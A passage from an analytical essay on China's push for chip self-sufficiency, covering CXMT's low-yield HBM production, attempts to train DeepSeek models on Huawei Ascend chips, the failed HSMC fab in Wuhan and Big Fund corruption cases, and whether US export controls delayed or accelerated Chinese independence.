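High-bandwidth memory may limit China's output more than processors do. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was making it in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own version without naming the source. The memory could have come from a Chinese partner making small quantities, from old stock, or from somewhere else, and each would imply a different future supply.

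The best candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of ordinary working memory. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E memory within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked. SK Hynix, which began volume production of the same generation in 2024, gets around 70 per cent. At those rates, CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number that work.

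A company would normally wait for a better yield before starting production, especially in a year when it could sell all the ordinary memory it made. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, connects CXMT's decision to start early to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing critical equipment. Starting early also gives CXMT's engineers practice, though it means spoiling more wafers.

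### Can developers train on Huawei's chips?

So far Chinese developers have used Huawei's chips mainly for inference (running finished models). Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together and developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

It is possible to train a large model on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), on about 6,000 of them. But Huawei made both the chips and the model. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

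In June 2026 a group including Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutes announced a partial success. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the group used at least 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to complete the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions after it has learned from vast amounts of data in pre-training. The group adjusted the whole model, so this was a proper test of the software.

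It was a much weaker test of scale, because at the performance Patel gave, 1,000 of these chips would need roughly 50 to 75 years to do the work of the ninety-day run on 100,000 H100s. The announcement also came from the Shenzhen government, which has its own reasons to praise a local company.

DeepSeek now plans to train its models on domestic chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that this was a major priority and that he expected Huawei's first deliveries of training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarises a Chinese report that the next model, V5, will be the first product of this plan. DeepSeek reportedly aims to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek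 V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

Meanwhile, DeepSeek has made it easier for others to run models on Ascend chips. On 1 December it open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses to do this (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). DeepInfer helps only with inference, but every Chinese company that adapts its software to Ascend has one less reason to go back to Nvidia.

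China's best models were some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. That gap is weak evidence about Chinese chips, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had trained mostly on Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules tightened or rented abroad. DeepSeek's V5 will be better evidence. If DeepSeek can pre-train it on Ascend chips without falling further behind, Huawei will have shown that its chips can support a frontier developer. If DeepSeek quietly moves the training back to Nvidia chips again, China is short of more than chips.

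### The factory that never made a chip

China's chip programme has also had failures similar to Libya's. The worst was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, which a district government in Wuhan set up in November 2017 with a company belonging to a man who called himself Cao Shan. KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* reports that he claimed to be a former vice-president of TSMC. TSMC had never had a vice-president of that name. His real name was Bao Enbao, and he had only finished primary school. He had taken the name Cao Shan from his family's driver.

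HSMC called itself a $20 billion project and said it would become second only to TSMC and Samsung in chip technology. The provincial government listed it as a key construction project, according to Caixin Global (2021). The founders persuaded Chiang Shang-yi, a celebrated engineer who had led research at TSMC, to run it. ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* notes that some of the founders had no college degree and none had a background in semiconductors.

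The money ran out and contractors stopped work. The district government took full control in late 2020, and the company closed in June 2021. Fortune (2024) reports that it had not produced any chips commercially.

The central government avoided Wuhan and Hubei's mistake of backing HSMC by asking for basic paperwork. SupChina's *How China’s would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* cites a local government report saying that the company got nothing from the national chip-support programmes because it failed to provide key documents.

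The national programme had its own scandals. In 2022 an anti-corruption crackdown centred on the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which is the state's main investor in the industry. In the best-known case that followed, Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve (Caixin Global, *China sentences former chip magnate to death with reprieve for corruption*, 2025). His crimes caused financial losses of more than 1.4 billion yuan ($195 million), according to Caixin Global's *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (2025). Among other things, he had arranged for an associate's company to buy properties too cheaply (Cui, *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*, 2025).

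Those losses are about 0.4 per cent of the 344 billion yuan that the Big Fund's third round raised in 2024. Theft on that scale will not stop China from making chips. Bad choices about which projects to support could cost far more and are harder to prosecute.

### Is China's programme neopatrimonial?

Hymans argues that rulers who govern through personal power ruin complex projects by meddling in them, which gives some reason to expect trouble in China's chip effort. A close ally of Xi oversees the strategy. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart, and few employees know what the others are doing, which was also true of Jafar's teams in Iraq. Some staff sleep at work and cannot go home during the week. The filmed desks and the bonuses are the kind of control from above that Hymans considers a poor substitute for professional pride. In Wuhan, officials backed an impostor because he promised what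 their superiors wanted.

Other features of China's effort fit badly. Xi has wanted semiconductor self-sufficiency for years, and there is no sign that he or Ding has ordered engineers to drop one method for another, as Hussein Kamel did. Rival teams are developing different light sources, so one man's mistaken choice would not necessarily ruin the effort. Lin's team published its results in a scientific journal, where foreign specialists can check them. China's engineers also seem to have plenty of the national feeling that Hymans thinks a successful project needs.

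Huawei's record is the strongest evidence against the view that a buyer that is cut off cannot make its own chips. It lost access to TSMC in 2020, and by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Huawei also has to put the chips into products that customers can reject, and if a Yuliangsheng machine ruins wafers on Huawei's production line, managers there will soon know. Neither Jafar nor HSMC faced such a test, and HSMC ran out of money before it had anything to sell.

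Huawei may be shielding chip engineers from politics, as General Nie did for China's nuclear scientists. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress, which presumably gives the company some say in what those leaders ask for. But this arrangement makes the programme depend heavily on one firm's judgement, and the secret EUV project has the fewest outside checks. The project's managers can report progress on the light source or the optics for years before anyone has to print a chip.

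So the label fits some of the local governments fairly well and Huawei rather badly. The theory would then predict that projects like HSMC fail while those that Huawei manages mostly work, which is roughly what has happened. But this is a weak test, because it relies on hindsight and only a few cases.

### Did the controls delay China or push it to become independent?

Supporters think the controls have held China back, while some critics think the controls started the programme that will end its dependence. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) says the matter is unclear and that China was always going to pursue independence in chips.

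There is good evidence that export restrictions have delayed China. Three of Reuters' sources, who had no obvious reason to make US policy look effective, said the restrictions had slowed the country's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The low yields at CXMT and the missing Zeiss optics are further evidence of delay.

The Global Times commentary takes the opposite view, that the controls have spurred Chinese innovation without slowing it. It is hard to believe that they haven't slowed it, but they may well have spurred it, because they gave Chinese equipment makers the customers they had lacked. Before the controls, a Chinese factory took a foolish risk if it bought an unproven local machine instead of one from ASML. Once factories could no longer count on ASML, local machines became worth testing, and their makers could start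 to learn from the faults. Huawei also had more reason to try local suppliers, and it later gained customers of its own when Chinese developers could not get enough of Nvidia's chips.

China seems to have wanted its own chip industry before the controls. The Big Fund dates from 2014 and HSMC from 2017, while the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018. The drive to recruit experts from abroad began in 2019, the year the United States blacklisted Huawei. The controls appear to have made China's ambition more urgent and given Huawei a reason to organise the industry.

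Export controls may both slow Chinese AI developers and speed up China's chip independence, in which case the argument is about timing. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls keep Chinese developers short of compute from 2022 but bring China's independence forward from 2040 to 2035. The United States would gain thirteen years with a weaker rival and lose five years of leverage, from 2035 to 2040. That is a good trade for someone who expects the most important developments in AI before 2035, but much less so for someone who expects a long contest.

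Comparing chipmaking tools of similar difficulty that came under restrictions at different times would help show whether export controls sped up Chinese toolmakers. If Chinese suppliers of each tool progressed mainly after foreign sales stopped, the controls probably sped them up. If they were progressing just as fast beforehand, state money and ambition explain more of their progress. A working Chinese EUV machine in 2030 would be less useful evidence, because nobody would know when China would have built one without the controls.

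Chinese companies wanted the H200 when Washington offered it in 2026, but Beijing held them back. This suggests that relaxing the controls would no longer restore China's dependence on American chips, though it does not show whether the controls led Beijing to reject that dependence or Beijing had always wanted to avoid it.

The most direct evidence about China's independence will come from SMIC's factories as their imported machines wear out. If Huawei's output keeps growing using Chinese DUV machines with Chinese lenses and memory from CXMT, foreign suppliers will have lost most of their leverage, even if the Shenzhen prototype never makes a chip. If output stalls once the foreign machines wear out and the stocks run out, much of today's apparent independence will have depended on earlier foreign purchases.
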